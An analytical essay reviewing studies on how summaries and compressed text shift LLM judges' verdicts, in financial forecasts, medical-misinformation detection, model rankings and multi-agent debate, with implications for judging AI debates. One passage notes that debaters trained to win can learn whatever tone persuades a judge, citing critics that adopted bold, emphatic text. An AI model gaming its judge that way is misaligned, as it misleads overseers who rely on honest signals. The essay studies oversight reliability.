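A summary can also overstate its source. On an earnings call, managers at Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, as an opportunity they could not yet put a figure on. They also warned that they could not rule out further problems with some older programmes. GPT-5.4-mini's summary read "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and omitted the warning. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read the full transcript but bullish when it read this summary. It stayed neutral when it read a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that kept both qualifications. Both summarisers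 had been told to preserve context.

Lee and colleagues found that decisions depended on which model wrote the summary. When they compared four models' summaries of the same documents, any two led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made decisions more bullish, and others made them more bearish. A model's summary of a debate could likewise favour one debater even if nobody asked for that, much as summaries changed the balance of parliamentary debates in the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

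### False medical videos that passed as real

The second experiment had right answers, all supplied by one researcher. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, collected Japanese YouTube videos about alternative medicine, COVID-19, cancer treatment, HPV vaccines and monosodium glutamate. The researcher labelled a video false if it contained false or misleading information that could harm someone who believed it. The final set had 64 false videos and 10 real ones, all with transcripts of at least 10,000 Japanese characters.

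A language model with 22 billion parameters judged each video from its title, its description and one of four texts:

- the full transcript
- a summary by a smaller model, Qwen2 7B
- passages that a retrieval program selected as relevant
- sentences that a model had picked out as medical, with some of the text around them

Wake and colleagues do not report how much shorter the compressed texts were, so readers cannot compare their results with the 4% in the financial study.

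| Text | False videos caught (of 64) | Real videos accepted (of 10) | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 63 | 4 | 90.5% | 0.52 |
| Summary | 32 | 8 | 54.1% | 0.21 |
| Retrieved passages | 50 | 7 | 77.0% | 0.37 |
| Medical sentences | 55 | 6 | 82.4% | 0.39 |

The judge let one false video through with the full transcript and 32, half of the total, with the summary. In training, letting false videos through would be the more harmful kind of error.

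The full transcript's lead is less secure than it looks, though. A judge that called every video false would be right 86.5% of the time, and the judge with full transcripts nearly did that. It called 69 of the 74 videos false, including six of the ten real ones. If real and false videos count equally, its accuracy is 69%, compared with 65% with summaries, 74% with retrieved passages and 73% with medical sentences. Each real video changes these averages by five points, so the differences between them mean little. The clearest finding is that every kind of shortening made the judge more willing to believe a video, and summaries did so most.

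Wake and colleagues looked for an explanation by counting words. Casual hedges such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that" were much rarer in the summaries than in the transcripts, while formal ones such as "it is considered that" were more common. Emotional words fell from about 4.4% of the text to 3.5%, and words to do with people, time and reasoning also declined. Institutional and technical terms took up a larger share. The summaries read more like articles than emotional, rambling talks, and the researchers suggest that this made them seem more trustworthy. Words expressing certainty declined along with tentative ones, so the summaries were not simply more assertive.

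This explanation is plausible but untested. The word counts measure how the texts differed but don't show which differences the judge responded to. The small summariser may also have left out some of the false claims, which the counts would not reveal. Rewriting the full transcripts in formal prose while keeping every claim would separate the effect of tone from that of missing content.

The results with medical sentences suggest that missing content alone affects the judge's decisions. The model that selected the sentences kept the speakers' own words, and the tone changed little. But in eight videos that a researcher checked by hand, the model found only 192 of 845 relevant sentences, or 23%. The judge passed nine false videos when it had only the selected sentences, compared with one when it had the full text.

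Tone may be a less reliable guide in an AI debate than in a video. A nervous or emotional speaker may reveal something unintentionally, whereas a debater trained to win can learn whatever tone persuades the judge. The critics in DeepMind's training experiment, for example, began using bold text and emphatic language. A summary that put both sides into the same flat prose could remove this kind of persuasion, but also any useful information in the tone.

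### One stored text for every reader

Shortening a text affects some readers more than others, which makes judges harder to compare. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, studied systems in which a language model, called the reader, answers a question using retrieved passages. For each question, they stored one shortened text and gave it to every reader, with up to 20 models in a single test. If a model instead wrote a new summary for each reader, the summaries could differ, and nobody could tell whether the reader or the summary caused a difference in the results.

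In the main test, 20 readers answered 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on more than one paragraph. They answered each question twice, once from ten full paragraphs and once from extracts selected by a program called RECOMP. The prompts with extracts were 28% as long as those with full paragraphs. Average accuracy rose from 33.0% with the full paragraphs to 40.4% with the extracts. The weakest reader gained 23.8 percentage points and the strongest lost 0.2, so the gap between them shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8.

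Much of this follows from arithmetic. The extracts turned wrong answers into right ones in 19.1% of all cases, which is about 29% of the answers that had been wrong. They also spoiled 36% of the answers that had been right. Suppose those two rates were the same for every reader. A reader that got 20% right from the full paragraphs would now get:

0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.29 ≈ 36%

A reader that got 50% right would drop to about 46%. Its gap with the stronger reader would shrink from 30 points to about 11, even though the extracts affected both readers in the same way, because the weaker reader started with more wrong answers that could be corrected and fewer right ones that could be lost.

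Once a gap is that small, two readers can easily swap places. Panthi and Abdelfattah measured how often pairs of readers did so when only the questions changed, and then when the text was shortened as well. Shortening added 16.7 percentage points to the rate of swaps on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, a second collection, written summaries added 32.7 points when only exact answers counted.

A simulation with the same two rates for every reader reproduced most of the extra swaps on HotpotQA but only about half of those on MuSiQue, so some readers seem to respond to summaries differently from others. One swap changed the winner on a score that gives partial credit. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B came first with the full paragraphs, but GPT-4.1-mini beat it when the top three read summaries. The winner on exact answers stayed the same.

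Suppose a developer tests two judges on summaries of AI debates and finds that the cheaper one is nearly as accurate. The summariser may have already found the decisive objection and included it in the summary, so the result would not show that the cheaper judge could find the objection in a long transcript. If the judge will only ever read summaries made in the same way, that doesn't matter, and the test on summaries is the right one. Otherwise the developer needs results for both summaries and full transcripts, and every judge should read the same stored summary of each debate.

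The same results suggest that using a better judge may help little while the summaries stay as they are, because even a strong judge can't consider an objection that the summary leaves out. But the size of the effect depends on the method. EXIT, another program that selects sentences, preserved 84% of the gap on HotpotQA and raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points.

### When less text helped

Panthi and Abdelfattah also provide the best evidence that a summary can improve a reader's answers. The table shows how much accuracy changed on average in the tests where every reader got the same written summary.

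| Collection | Readers | Change with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 10 | +18.4 points |
| HotpotQA | 9 | +13.6 points |
| LongMemEval (long chat histories) | 15 | +4.2 points |
| TriviaQA | 13 | −0.4 points |
| NQ-Open | 20 | −1.9 points |

About 90% of the paragraphs in MuSiQue are there to distract, so a summary can remove a great deal of noise. But the summariser could draw on as many as twenty paragraphs, while readers without a summary got only the first eight, so some of the gain from summaries probably came from evidence those readers never saw.

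Debates can contain noise, though they are unlikely to be nine-tenths irrelevant, since both sides are arguing about the question. In *MADRAG* (2026), a model scores essays after reading an exchange between an advocate and a sceptic. Its agreement with the reference scores dropped sharply when the transcript included a second round. The paper suggests that longer debates bring more wordiness, drift and contradiction. Agreement was close to zero when the model read only the sceptic's side, so what is removed matters as well as how much. The drop with a second round is evidence for stopping a debate early, but it doesn't show whether a summary of both rounds would have done as well as the first round alone.

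*Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests summaries of actual debates, although these debates have no judge and no assigned sides. Three copies of a model each solve a problem, read what all three wrote in earlier rounds, and try again. After five rounds, a majority vote decides the answer. In one condition the copies read the full history, and in another they read a summary that points out where they agreed and disagreed. A third condition tests the paper's main proposal, which turns the history into an image.

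Wu and colleagues tested four models on three sets of mathematics and science problems, and accuracy was higher with summaries in all 12 combinations. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points and averaged 1.3. Summaries cut the text the models had to read by about 70%, for example from 59,200 tokens to 18,000. Total running time still rose by about 6%, because a model had to write a new summary after every round.

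Several things weaken this result. In at least one of the tests, the full history was too long for the model by the fifth round, so the researchers cut it off. Some of the summary's advantage may therefore come from being compared with an incomplete transcript. The paper gives no margins of error, and a gain of 1.2 points on the science questions is only about five questions out of 448. It also reports accuracies of both 46.8% and 76.3% for what appears to be the same test of the image method, so its figures need checking.

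Wu and colleagues think that full histories are noisy because they repeat arguments and preserve wrong approaches that the models have already abandoned. Removing this material could help a judge too. But the debating models could also recover from a bad summary, because each one solved the problem again in every round and the other two could outvote one that made an error. The paper's theoretical argument depends on this outvoting, since it assumes that each copy's compressed history loses different information, independently of the others, so that most of them keep what matters. A judge who reads only one summary has no other source for the answer if that summary omits it.

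### Checking two summaries against the source

To correct distorted summaries, Lee and colleagues first have GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarise the same document, with instructions to keep the context that gives a figure its meaning. An AI agent then compares the two summaries. Where they disagree, it searches the document for the relevant words and reads a short passage around each match, rather than reading the whole document. It must make at least four of these checks.

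The agent marks each claim it checks as supported, unclear or overclaiming. It also notes whether each summary covers the important passages it found in its searches. It then picks the summary that overclaims less or, if they overclaim about equally, the one with better coverage. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose the summary with the warnings over the one that called Golden Dome a main source of growth.

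The agent has to choose one summary exactly as written. In early trials, the researchers let it edit the text, but its edits tended to separate claims from their context and made decisions less faithful.

Compared with ordinary bullet summaries, the full procedure reduced the share of decisions that flipped from 31.5% to 19.5% for management reports and from 24.9% to 19.9% for earnings calls. Some decisions would flip on rereading anyway. Excluding those, the procedure eliminated about half of the flips for the reports and a quarter for the calls.

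Most of the improvement came from the better instructions, which by themselves account for 10.3 of the 12.0 points gained on reports and 2.8 of the 5.0 gained on calls. To isolate the effect of the source checks, Lee and colleagues compared the agent's choice with a random choice between the same two summaries. With Gemini as the investor, the agent's choice reduced flips by 2.0 points on reports, which could be chance, and by 3.7 points on calls, which probably was not. The whole procedure was not reliably better than a single summary written with the better instructions.

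Unlike the ordinary instructions, those instructions not only emphasised context but also specified that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment from the bullets, and that the bullets should lead to the same judgment as the full document. Someone who wants a summary of a debate can just as easily tell the summariser what question the judge has to decide.

The source checks were also cheap. Summarising all 300 management reports cost $6.69 with the ordinary instructions and $9.07, or about three cents per report, with the repair. For earnings calls, the repair roughly doubled the cost, from $3.83 to $7.52.

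Lee and colleagues also tried the repair in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, where they could check the forecasts against actual returns. The forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with full documents, but more accurate with repaired summaries, which raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns by 8.3%. This would mean that some departures from the full document were improvements. But the paper gives neither the correlations themselves nor any margin of error, so the correlation may still have been weak after the increase.

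The repair cannot fix an omission that both summaries share. This follows from its design, although the paper does not test it. Suppose two models summarise the contract debate and both leave out Schedule F. Their summaries agree that the buyer may cancel, so the agent has no disagreement to resolve by checking that part of the contract. Even if the agent found Schedule F while checking something else, it could not add it, because it can only choose between the two summaries. Using two different models makes a shared omission less likely, but they may well overlook the same things, such as a point that appears only once.

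After the repair, about one decision in five still flipped, roughly three times the rate on rereading. Lee and colleagues do not say how many of those flips came from points that both summaries had missed. Letting the agent attach a passage word for word, without editing either summary, might prevent some of them if something led the agent to the passage. In a debate, the side hurt by the omission could point the agent to it, since that side has read the whole transcript and has a strong reason to object.

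As a further safeguard, the commercial product goes back to the original document if a summary changes the decision and the repair does not resolve the difference. This works for software because it can judge both versions and compare the results. A person who needed the summary because the transcript was too long to read has no full-text verdict to compare it with.
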